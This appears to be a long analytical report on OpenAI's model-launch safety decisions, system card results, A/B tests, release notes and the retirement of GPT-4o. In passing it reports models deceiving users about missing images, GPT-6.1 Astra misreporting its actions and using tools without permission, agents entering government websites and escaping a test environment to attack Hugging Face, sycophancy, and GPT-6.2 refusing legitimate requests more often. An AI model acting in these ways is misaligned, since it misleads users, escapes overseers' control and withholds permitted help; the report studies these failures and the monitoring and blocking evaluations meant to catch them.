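Simo told reporters that OpenAI was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety", naming self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The scores support this for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which improved in ten of the eleven categories of the Production Benchmarks and kept a perfect score in the other. GPT-5.2 Instant improved in five and got worse in five, including emotional reliance, where the decline was tiny (0.945 to 0.938) and may have been noise. Its failure rate on mental health fell from 11.7% to 0.5%.

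The results were more mixed on deception, one of the problems OpenAI had said in May could block a launch. In samples of A/B traffic, the share of deceptive answers fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But OpenAI also removed the images from a set of questions about charts to check whether the model would answer anyway. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for its predecessor. With looser instructions, the figures were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI said this was because the model put the formatting instruction ahead of admitting that it could see no image.

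Releasing the model was reasonable, since deception in real traffic had fallen by almost four fifths and the missing images were an artificial case. According to the card, GPT-5.2 had also failed some image tests on self-harm, so staff read the failures by hand, found that the automated grader had made mistakes, and concluded that the model "meets safety launch requirements". OpenAI therefore has launch requirements for at least some behaviour, though it did not publish them in the card, and its staff can overrule a poor automated test result.

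### Self-harm and GPT-5.3 Instant

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it had trained to give fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. The score on the fixed self-harm test fell from 0.923 to 0.895. That is 105 bad answers per 1,000 of these hard conversations instead of 77, or 36% more. The score on the simulated conversations fell less, from 0.920 to 0.911.

OpenAI acknowledged the self-harm regression in the card. It dismissed the declines on graphic violence and violent wrongdoing as having low statistical significance, but did not say this about self-harm. The model scored 10.1 percentage points lower in a separate test of health advice, on when to ask for more information before referring someone to emergency care.

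However, OpenAI had looked at safety in its A/B tests and "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses for self-harm". It released the model and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave conflicting results.

A later result makes it unlikely that the offline decline was a fluke. When OpenAI retested its Instant models for the GPT-5.5 Instant card in May, GPT-5.2 Instant failed 6.4% of the self-harm prompts and GPT-5.3 Instant failed 11.6%. The gap had grown from 2.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

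The offline and A/B results could both be correct. GPT-5.3 Instant may have got worse only in the long, difficult conversations in the offline test, which are rare in real use. ChatGPT also has safeguards around the model that can protect users in an A/B test, but OpenAI says it runs the offline tests without them. It is also possible that bad answers increased among real users and the A/B test was too small to show it.

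### What a small A/B test can miss

In its account of the April update, OpenAI described its A/B tests as small in scale. Small tests can miss increases in rare harms. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an A/B test gives 20,000 people the old model and 20,000 the new one. Each group would include about 14 people with such signs. If the old model gave a harmful answer to one in ten of them and the new model to two in ten, the test would produce an average of 1.4 harmful cases with the old model and 2.8 with the new one.

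Counts this small vary a lot by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, there is about a 1 in 3 chance that the new model's group will have no more cases than the old one's. OpenAI could then truthfully report that it had observed no increase, even though the new model was twice as harmful. Grading errors can also hide the difference. If the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 ordinary users, it adds two false cases to each group, which is more than the number of real cases in the old model's group.

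OpenAI would need about 330,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 2 million in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 36% increase, like the one in GPT-5.3 Instant's offline failures.

OpenAI can run trials with groups of that size. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 330,000 is 0.04% of them. A larger trial exposes more people to a model that may be worse, and in this example it would cause about 23 extra harmful cases, but releasing the model to all 800 million users would cause about 56,000. If the company suspects a rare harm, it is much safer to run a larger trial, and stop it as soon as the harm becomes clear, than to launch the model and monitor for harm.

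OpenAI gave no group sizes, rates or error bars for the self-harm result in the GPT-5.3 Instant card. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the A/B test was good evidence of safety or was unlikely to detect a problem even if there was one.

### How this differs from April 2025

In both April 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI launched a model despite a warning from people or tests meant to find faults, while data from users was reassuring. Its May 2025 promise was about this kind of conflict between warnings and user data.

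The March decision was better in several ways. The warning was a measured result, so staff could discuss how much worse the model was. OpenAI used the A/B test to look for the harm itself, while in April it had mainly measured whether people liked the answers and how they used the product. It disclosed the regression on launch day, whereas in April users had to discover the sycophancy themselves. The decline was also modest. GPT-5.3 Instant still did better on self-harm than GPT-5.1 Instant had, and its failure rate on emotional reliance fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

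A bad answer about self-harm can be far more dangerous than most flattery. OpenAI also took reassurance from the A/B result only four months after it warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that such measurements have wide error bars. The release did not break OpenAI's May 2025 promise, which left it free to weigh the evidence. But OpenAI did not explain why it gave more weight to the A/B test, and readers of the card can't tell what self-harm result would have been bad enough to delay the model.

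### Small declines that add up

With GPT-5.5 Instant, released on 5 May 2026, OpenAI began to mark which changes in its main table of Instant scores were statistically significant. It used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If the new model is worse on 13 such prompts and better on 7, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The change would not be marked as significant, though the new model might well be worse.

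By this method, GPT-5.5 Instant was comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant on self-harm, with failure rates of 12.2% and 11.6%. The A/B tests again showed no increase in bad answers. OpenAI repeated its March promise to investigate the differences between offline and online results, but did not report what it had learned about GPT-5.3 Instant.

Comparing the new model only with its predecessor hides a longer decline. OpenAI's table also includes GPT-5.2 Instant, which failed only 6.4% of the same prompts. The failure rate had nearly doubled over two launches, but most of the increase came with GPT-5.3 Instant, which was now the baseline. Failures on sexual content involving minors rose with three launches in a row, from 7.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 9.2%, 15.5% and 19.0%, and OpenAI did not mark the last increase as significant. If each model only has to match the one before it, quality can fall a long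 way without any single launch looking bad. A fixed minimum score or a comparison with the best earlier model would prevent this.

OpenAI launched the model despite a significant decline, with failures rising from 13.3% to 29.7% on gore and from 14.3% to 19.4% on sexual content. It relied on protections outside the model, including a filter for graphic erotic material and extra restrictions for users it believes may be under 18. That can be a sound decision if the filters work. Flattery is harder to filter because a sycophantic answer may contain nothing that would be objectionable in another conversation.

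### Launches that OpenAI did stop

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had been due in October and was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and worse at "scope authorization", meaning that it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

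The Wall Street Journal described the launch as scrapped, while Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Both descriptions have some basis, since OpenAI gave up this version but said it would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Jain explained that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's promise to block launches has some effect on its decisions. OpenAI had named deception in May 2025 as a possible reason to stop a launch, and here it gave up a more capable product partly because of deception. It was also under outside pressure to act. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump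 the next day. OpenAI therefore had more to gain from appearing cautious, but the regressions were still real.

It is unclear from this case whether a tester's unease alone would be enough to stop a launch, because the researchers also had test scores to support their concerns. GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests, which measure how closely a model's behavior matches what people want from it. OpenAI has not publicly reported stopping a launch because a model flattered users or because its personality felt wrong.

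Expert judgment played a larger part in OpenAI's decisions about "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for erotic conversations. Altman announced it in October 2025, and OpenAI delayed it twice before shelving it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). NDTV reported that members of OpenAI's council on well-being had warned in January that users might become emotionally attached to the chatbot. The council opposed the feature unanimously, and one member spoke of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

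Those warnings were qualitative and concerned emotional reliance, so they resemble the testers' objection to HH more closely than the GPT-6.1 Astra results do. But the advisers' warnings were only one reason the feature was stopped. Employees and investors also objected, and the system for estimating users' ages mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would give about 12 million of them access. The May promise also covered only model launches, and adult mode was a feature.

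### Who approves behaviour now

OpenAI promised in May 2025 that a model's behaviour would be explicitly approved, but it has not said publicly who gives that approval. In an August memo, chief research officer Mark Chen moved the Model Behavior team, which had been separate, under Max Schwarzer, the head of the Post Training group, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*.

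OpenAI's job advertisement *Agent Post-Training, Personality* gives some idea of how the company now organises this work. OpenAI wants people who can turn "qualitative judgments about model behavior" into evaluations, graders and changes to training. The advertisement describes honest disagreement as part of a good personality. But the same employees would also study user signals to learn which behaviours lead to trust, satisfaction and "continued use". They would follow projects from the first sign of a behavioural failure through to launch, so they would partly be judging their own work.

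OpenAI made a similar change to its safety teams in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke's departure as head of safety systems became public. The teams now report to Mia Glaese, who holds the new post of vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Jain became interim head of safety systems. Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay or block a product.

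In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only two months after the July reorganisation. The cancellation suggests that safety staff inside research can still stop a launch, at least when test results are poor and the company is under pressure. It is less clear whether the people who judge ChatGPT's tone have the same power. Jain publicly explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, but nobody has done the same for a decision about personality.

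### Should a tester's unease stop a launch?

OpenAI's promise lets it stop a launch because of a subjective warning but does not require it to. A good reason for a stricter rule is that people can notice faults nobody has thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but the staff who talked with HH could tell that something was wrong.

Weighing the potential harms can also favour caution. Let D be the harm from delaying a model and H the harm from releasing one with a serious flaw. If the delay would reveal the flaw, OpenAI should hold the model whenever the chance of a flaw is greater than D/H. Suppose a flawed launch would do 20 times as much harm as a two-week delay. OpenAI should then wait if the chance of a serious flaw is above 5%. Unease among several experienced testers could easily justify an estimate that high.

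Most of their warnings might still be false alarms. Suppose that 5 in 100 candidate models have a serious flaw, and that the testers object to 80% of the flawed models but also to 20% of the sound ones. They would object to 4 flawed models and 19 sound ones, so about five in six objections would be mistaken. With the relative harms given above, OpenAI should still hold all 23, because 4 in 23 is about 17%. If a flawed launch were only four times as harmful as a delay, the threshold would be 25%, and an objection alone would not justify holding a model. Much of the disagreement about vetoes therefore depends on how bad a sycophantic launch is compared with a late one.

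The number of people who hold a veto also matters. If each of ten testers independently and wrongly objected to 5% of sound models, about 40% of sound models would draw an objection from at least one tester. A company that let every tester stop a launch would soon start ignoring their objections or choosing testers who rarely objected.

A feeling that a model is "slightly off" also has no pass threshold, and engineers may not know what to change or when they have changed enough. Some testers might reject any warm model because of their own tastes, though many users want one, and Surge AI's evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o to the more restrained GPT-5.

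Delaying a launch can also keep a worse model in use. If OpenAI had held back GPT-5.2 Thinking because it invented answers about missing images, users would have stayed with GPT-5.1 Thinking, which failed 31.6% of the hard mental health prompts, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Every launch includes many changes, so blocking one over a single fault also delays all its fixes.

These are good objections to a permanent veto by any one tester, but weaker ones to a short, automatic hold. If the team that judges behaviour objected, the launch could pause for a week or two while the team collected the answers that bothered them and engineers turned these into a rough test. A named executive could then release the model, but would have to record why. OpenAI could make an exception for a model that was clearly safer than the one in use. Such a hold would probably have worked in April 2025,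 since the testers could point to over-the-top validation and OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations. Mowshowitz's proposal is stricter because the model would wait until someone persuaded the testers, which gives them the final say.

### Blocking evaluations for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had begun requiring a model to pass some alignment tests before even its own staff could use it widely. It introduced this requirement for GPT-6 Astra, after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first tightened its controls on training and testing, and soon afterwards determined that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without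 a person guiding each step.

Because of these abilities, the framework required safeguards for use inside the company as well as by the public. Astra models had to go through the blocking evaluations and a period of restricted use before OpenAI made them broadly available to staff as coding agents. A monitoring system alerts people who can stop a model's work, and OpenAI paused any work that did not yet meet the new rules.

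In May 2025, OpenAI promised to "formally consider" behaviour problems before releasing a model to users. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which applies the same idea at an earlier stage and in firmer language. OpenAI did not publish the pass marks for this process, so outsiders can't judge how strict it is.

OpenAI lists the process among its protections against harmful cyber actions, whether they result from misuse or from the model's own misalignment. The process mainly addresses the risk that an agent will exceed its permissions on company systems, whereas the 2025 promise followed from a chatbot that told people what they wanted to hear. The two risks overlap when an agent lies about its work, since it is also telling people something they would like to believe. OpenAI has not said that the blocking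 evaluations cover sycophancy or emotional reliance. A model that praises every business plan could pass a test of whether an agent stays within its permissions, because it takes no unauthorised action.

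## Opt-in testing and what users are told

In May 2025, OpenAI promised that volunteers would, in some cases, try a model before launch and comment on it. It also promised to announce every update to ChatGPT's models and explain the update's known limitations. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever ran the volunteer tests for a default model or a personality. It announces most updates and usually describes how answers will change, but none of its 16 release notes about the default model between May 2025 and October 2026 has a section on limitations.

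### No trace of an alpha phase

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which cover the whole product, and its separate *Model Release Notes* are the obvious places to look for an alpha phase. Neither contains an invitation, a sign-up route or eligibility rules for testing a default model, or any case in which volunteers' comments changed or delayed such a model.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that early testers of GPT-5.2 Instant had noticed more clearly structured explanations. But it had also cited early testers in March 2025, before it promised an alpha phase, so the phrase is not evidence of a new practice. Axios reported that the early testers OpenAI quoted at the GPT-5.2 launch included Box, Notion, Windsurf and Zoom. Software companies testing a model for their own products are unlikely to notice how it responds to people with personal problems, such as someone who wants to leave their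 husband.

Several other programmes resemble an alpha phase in some respects.

| Programme | Did users choose to take part? | Before general release? | Default model or personality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pulse preview, September 2025 | Yes, if they paid for the Pro plan | Yes | No, a daily briefing feature |
| GPT-5.1 early-access toggle, November 2025 | Enterprise and education customers only | No, the rollout had begun | Yes |
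| Health waitlist, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, a health feature |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 2026 | Selected partners only | Yes | No, it was not in ChatGPT |

The closest example of opt-in testing is the waitlist for Health, a part of ChatGPT that connects to users' medical records. It shows that OpenAI can run an opt-in trial and tell the public about it. OpenAI first admitted a small group from the waitlist so that it could learn from them. When it opened the feature more widely in July 2026, it wrote that the new version built on early testers' feedback.

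The GPT-5.6 preview was much more restricted. OpenAI described it as "not a broad self-service program" and limited it to organisations with an OpenAI account representative.

TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased features, reported that an "alpha models" section briefly appeared in some users' ChatGPT model menus. The section held experimental agents, which use a browser and other tools to complete tasks, so it was not a trial of ChatGPT's ordinary personality.

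Digital Today reported that before GPT-5.6 came out, some ChatGPT users suspected they were already getting answers from it, but that OpenAI had not confirmed this. If the users were right, they were probably in an A/B test that they had not chosen to join and had not been told about.

OpenAI also gathered public comments through a process it calls Collective Alignment, then changed parts of the Model Spec in September 2025. The participants' views on how models should behave were useful, but they could not have found a fault that appears only when someone talks to a particular model.

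### What the silence shows

An opt-in trial is harder to keep quiet than an internal test, because the company has to find volunteers and the volunteers can talk. The lack of any trace of a trial is therefore stronger evidence that none happened than a missing score in a system card is that a test wasn't run. It isn't proof, because OpenAI could have emailed a few hundred people and asked them to keep the trial secret. Even if volunteers did test a default model, nobody outside OpenAI can see that they made any difference.

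In practice, OpenAI has collected this kind of feedback from all users after launch. It made GPT-5 warmer and designed GPT-5.3 Instant partly in response to complaints about earlier versions, and it updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice in the model's first two months. Hundreds of millions of users will find more faults than a few thousand volunteers, but an alpha phase was meant to find faults before everyone was exposed to them.

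### Would volunteers object to flattery?

Volunteers select themselves, and people who sign up to test a chatbot probably like it more than the average user does. Some of those who dislike its manner will have stopped using it. Suppose 40% of users prefer a flattering version of a model and are twice as likely to volunteer as other users. They would make up about 57% of the volunteers (0.8 / 1.4), so OpenAI would see a majority for the version that most of its users like less.

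Even a representative group might favour flattery, since OpenAI and Cheng, Lee and colleagues have both found that users sometimes do. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that early testers thought a new version of GPT-4o, GG, better understood what they meant, especially in creative and collaborative work. GG was one of the updates that Altman soon called too sycophantic. The testers may have had complaints that OpenAI did not publish, but the feedback it published included no warning of sycophancy.

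Volunteers could also be useful, because the power users who noticed the sycophancy in April 2025 are the kind of people most likely to join an alpha. Their usefulness depends largely on whether OpenAI asks them for answers that worried them or only which model they prefer. A preference question would have the same weakness as the April A/B test, with a less representative sample. But one good transcript of a worrying answer could reveal a problem even if every other volunteer loved the model.

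Volunteers would be much less useful for finding rare harms. A group of 10,000 might include only about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and those seven may be the least likely to complain that ChatGPT agrees with them too much. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving volunteers tasks, such as arguing for something they know to be false and recording when the model starts to agree.

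### Sixteen release notes

The table lists entries from May 2025 to October 2026 in OpenAI's two logs about ChatGPT's default model for text chats. It leaves out voice, the smaller models used after users reach a limit, and models that users must select.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | GPT-4o | Uses the image tool more reliably |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Smart and fast, with automatic switching between models |
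| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer, with no measured rise in sycophancy |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Recognises and responds to distress better |
| 22 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, for signed-out users | Gives higher-quality answers |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational, with less jargon |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Clearer structure, same warm tone |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, adapts its tone |
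| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured, puts key points first |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of answers |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More accurate, tighter, fewer emojis |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, fewer bullet points |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Handles constraints and pushback better |
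| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | More reliable facts, more focused answers |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Adds visuals and interactive tools to answers |

Fourteen of the 16 notes describe a change in how ChatGPT answers. The exceptions are the notes on the October 2025 switch for signed-out users and on the GPT-5 launch, when OpenAI also failed to mention that GPT-4o was about to be removed. Some of the notes are good. In March 2026, OpenAI quoted phrases it was trying to remove, such as "You'll never believe…", so users could check whether they had gone. In January, it announced a small change to the system prompt that it could easily have made without telling anyone.

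OpenAI had also described the sycophantic April update in a release note, saying that GPT-4o would be "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". That note would have counted as a description in this audit, but OpenAI did not use it to tell users what might go wrong, so the second half of its promise mattered more.

None of the 16 entries has a section on limitations. The one from 15 August 2025 comes closest, because OpenAI admitted there that it was still learning how to train for warmth without excessive flattery. It is also the only entry that mentions sycophancy.

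The 24 June 2026 entry most needed such a warning. OpenAI wrote that when users "push back on an answer", GPT-5.5 Instant should adapt "instead of repeating its original approach". Adapting is an improvement if the user has added a fact or explained what they wanted, but it is sycophancy if the model was right and the user is merely annoyed. OpenAI did not say whether it had checked that the model could distinguish these cases.

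In June 2025, within six weeks of its promise, OpenAI included a limitations section in three other entries. It warned that ChatGPT's voice might produce sounds resembling adverts or background music, that the reasoning model o3-pro could not generate images, and that search answers might be longer than before. No entry in the main log after that month has such a section, although OpenAI still mentions some weaknesses of new features in passing.

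When OpenAI mentions no limitations, it may not have known of any. But in the system cards for GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, it had reported declines on safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) says that small improvements make a big difference because hundreds of millions of people use the model every day. Small declines must matter for the same reason.

OpenAI has continued to put important drawbacks in system cards. It brought GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT users in November 2026. According to *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026), an article written with AI assistance, the system card reported that the model refused legitimate requests slightly more often and held more firmly to OpenAI's defaults, even where users may change them. Users would notice both changes, and a release note could describe them in one sentence.

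Users who follow only one of OpenAI's logs can also miss updates. As of August 2026, OpenAI had left seven of these updates out of its *Model Release Notes*, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the warmer GPT-5. The main log includes all seven but omits the small GPT-4o change of May 2025.

### Changes that users learned about late

OpenAI also changed some optional models without announcing it first. On 6 June 2025, it said it was rolling back an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags. It had deployed the update less than a week earlier, and neither log had mentioned it before the rollback announcement. The monitoring worked well in this case, but the announcement came too late to help users who had already noticed something odd.

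A later change went unannounced for longer. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons at its Standard and Light settings, after observing that users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally reduced reasoning time at the Extended setting, which people choose for more careful work. OpenAI published release notes on eight dates before it disclosed all three reductions on 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting. It may not have noticed the accidental reduction until February, but it had made the other two deliberately.

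The date of GPT-5.3 Instant's release is less clear. OpenAI announced the model on 3 March 2026 but wrote in the system card that it had tested "the version shipped on 2/26/2026", five days earlier. Some users may have had the model before the announcement, perhaps in an A/B test. "Shipped" could also mean only that the engineers had finished the model.

### The GPT-5.3 Instant announcement

OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.3 Instant's limitations at launch, though not all in the same place. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement on OpenAI's website, was unusually frank about the change in tone. It said that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe", assume too much about users' feelings and lecture them before answering. It also showed both models' answers to the same questions. When asked about the trajectory of a very long archery shot, GPT-5.2 Instant began with what it would not help with, while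 GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the arrow's weight and the distance.

In another example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", and OpenAI praised GPT-5.3 Instant for leaving this out. But the new model's answer still flatters the user. It suggests that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", includes the heading "You might not be the problem", and credits the user with wanting authenticity, respect and depth. It also mentions that the user is moving to New York, so the model may have had more information about them than the one-line question provides. OpenAI nevertheless chose this answer to illustrate a better tone and did not comment on the flattery.

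The only limitation OpenAI listed in the announcement's "Limitations" section is that ChatGPT can sound stilted or too literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The section's other item is a plan to keep monitoring feedback on tone. On safety, OpenAI wrote only that it had done comprehensive training and evaluations, and referred readers to the system card.

That reference led to the card's page on OpenAI's main website, which also gave a short list of improvements and did not mention the regressions. OpenAI reported them in the full card, writing that the model did worse on average than GPT-5.2 Instant in its tests of disallowed content. VentureBeat's report on the model covered both the stilted Korean and Japanese and the declines on sexual content and self-harm. The release note of the same day mentioned neither.

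OpenAI's announcement included test results that favoured the model, such as a 26.8% fall in hallucinations on high-stakes questions when it could search the web, but left out the safety test results. OpenAI had reasons to omit them. They came from deliberately difficult conversations, and a headline figure could have frightened people who may have been at no greater risk. Still, OpenAI could have said in one sentence that the model had done worse on some difficult safety tests and that it was investigating.

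The omission matters more because OpenAI was advertising fewer refusals and caveats. A model that refuses less may also answer more questions that it should refuse, so the advertised improvement and the undisclosed decline could have come from the same change. OpenAI has not said whether they did. Parents or teachers deciding whether to let a teenager use ChatGPT would want to know about the decline in how it handles self-harm more than about its ability in Japanese.

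### Switching models during sensitive chats

In September 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was moving sensitive conversations to another model without clearly telling them. OpenAI published release notes on ten dates that month and did not mention the practice in any of them.

In its 3 October release note, OpenAI said its router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. It had described this in a recent blog post. From then on, the router would send them to the updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. Those models included GPT-4o, which paying users had been able to select again since August. Someone who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o could therefore get an answer from GPT-5 Instant when the conversation became sensitive.

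OpenAI said that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked". The company had announced the general practice of switching models, but users could find out about a particular switch only if they suspected it and asked. Most people would not think to ask, especially in a crisis.

The switch was probably good for users' safety, since GPT-5 had done better than GPT-4o in outside tests of delusional conversations. Asking people in distress for permission could also defeat the purpose, since some would refuse. But OpenAI could tell users about a switch without asking for consent, for example by showing the model's name under every ChatGPT answer. Users wouldn't have to ask which model had answered, and no special warning would single out people in distress.

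Hidden switches also make users' opinions less reliable. A person who believes they are talking to GPT-4o may praise or blame it for an answer from GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI can check its records to see which model wrote the answer, but readers of that person's review or complaint can't.

OpenAI has since removed some of the other reasons for switching models. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gave Plus and Pro users both quick replies and longer reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped moving those users automatically from Instant to Thinking. OpenAI wrote in the release note that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", but did not explain there what triggers a switch, which model takes over or whether the user sees a notice.

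## The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first did so in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5, but restored the old model within days because users protested. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision. The protesters wanted to keep a model that had scored as more sycophantic than its replacement on OpenAI's own test.

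### Two removals

GPT-5 became the default model on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Within days, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and OpenAI restored the model for paying users. Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

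Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestreamed Q&A with Altman in late October. He said the model was harming some users but promised paying adults would keep access to it, at least for now, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, and it retired the model on 13 February as planned. By Wu's count, the model had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default. Users could still open their old conversations, but a newer model wrote any new replies.

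Developers using the API had separate deadlines. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the same page.

| Access to GPT-4o | Notice | End | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, paying users | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| API, the version used in ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| API, May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
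| API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

Businesses and universities kept GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The October shutdown of older API models went ahead on schedule, as Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*.

In early December 2026, OpenAI still serves two versions of GPT-4o to developers. It gave three months' notice of their shutdown, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It did not say on that page whether either exception applied. In October, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

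Both surviving versions date from 2024, before the early 2025 updates that Altman called too sycophantic, so neither is the one that ChatGPT's users want back. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that month's improvements to a fixed, dated version for developers. According to Wu, it had not done so by August 2026. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI shut off the version used in ChatGPT.

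Only OpenAI can still test the April 2025 update. The company will shut down the original GPT-5 in the API on 11 December 2026 and the last two GPT-4o versions five weeks later. After that, outside researchers will need a special arrangement with OpenAI to repeat the comparisons between the two models.

### Why OpenAI retired it

OpenAI said in its January announcement that it was withdrawing GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models now had its strengths. Some paying users had said in August that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI wrote that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's tone.

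People briefed on the decision gave The Wall Street Journal a further reason. They said officials had told internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. The newspaper's owner has a content-licensing deal with OpenAI, so it has no obvious motive to invent an unflattering account.

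All these reasons could be true, but neither low use nor safety explains everything OpenAI did. OpenAI partly caused the low use itself, because it offered GPT-4o only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. And if safety had been urgent, OpenAI probably would not have left the model in ChatGPT for six months after restoring it, or in companies' custom versions for another seven weeks.

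OpenAI's announcement did not mention harm or sycophancy as a reason for the withdrawal. This may have been out of tact, since the Journal reported that staff had worked on how to break the news respectfully. People grieving for a companion might not have wanted to hear that it was dangerous, but they also had the most reason to know. OpenAI's promise to explain known limitations covered updates, not retirements. Still, a user who read only the announcement would have concluded that GPT-4o was unpopular and outdated, and might have looked for a similar model elsewhere.

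### How many people still used it

OpenAI published a percentage but not the number of users, so estimates of how many people lost GPT-4o vary widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied the 0.1% to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. Applying it to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users gives about 800,000. The Wall Street Journal wrote more cautiously that it could be hundreds of thousands.

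OpenAI's phrase, "0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day", allows either calculation. It refers to people who chose the model on a given day, but leaves unclear whether the percentage is of that day's users or of a larger group. The low estimate also depends on a doubtful figure of 100 million daily users. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, that would mean only one in eight opened it on an average day. If half of them did, there would be 400 million daily users and the estimate would be 400,000.

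Even the correct daily figure would leave out people who used GPT-4o less often. If users typically opened it every other day, about twice as many people relied on it as used it on any one day.

### The #Keep4o protest

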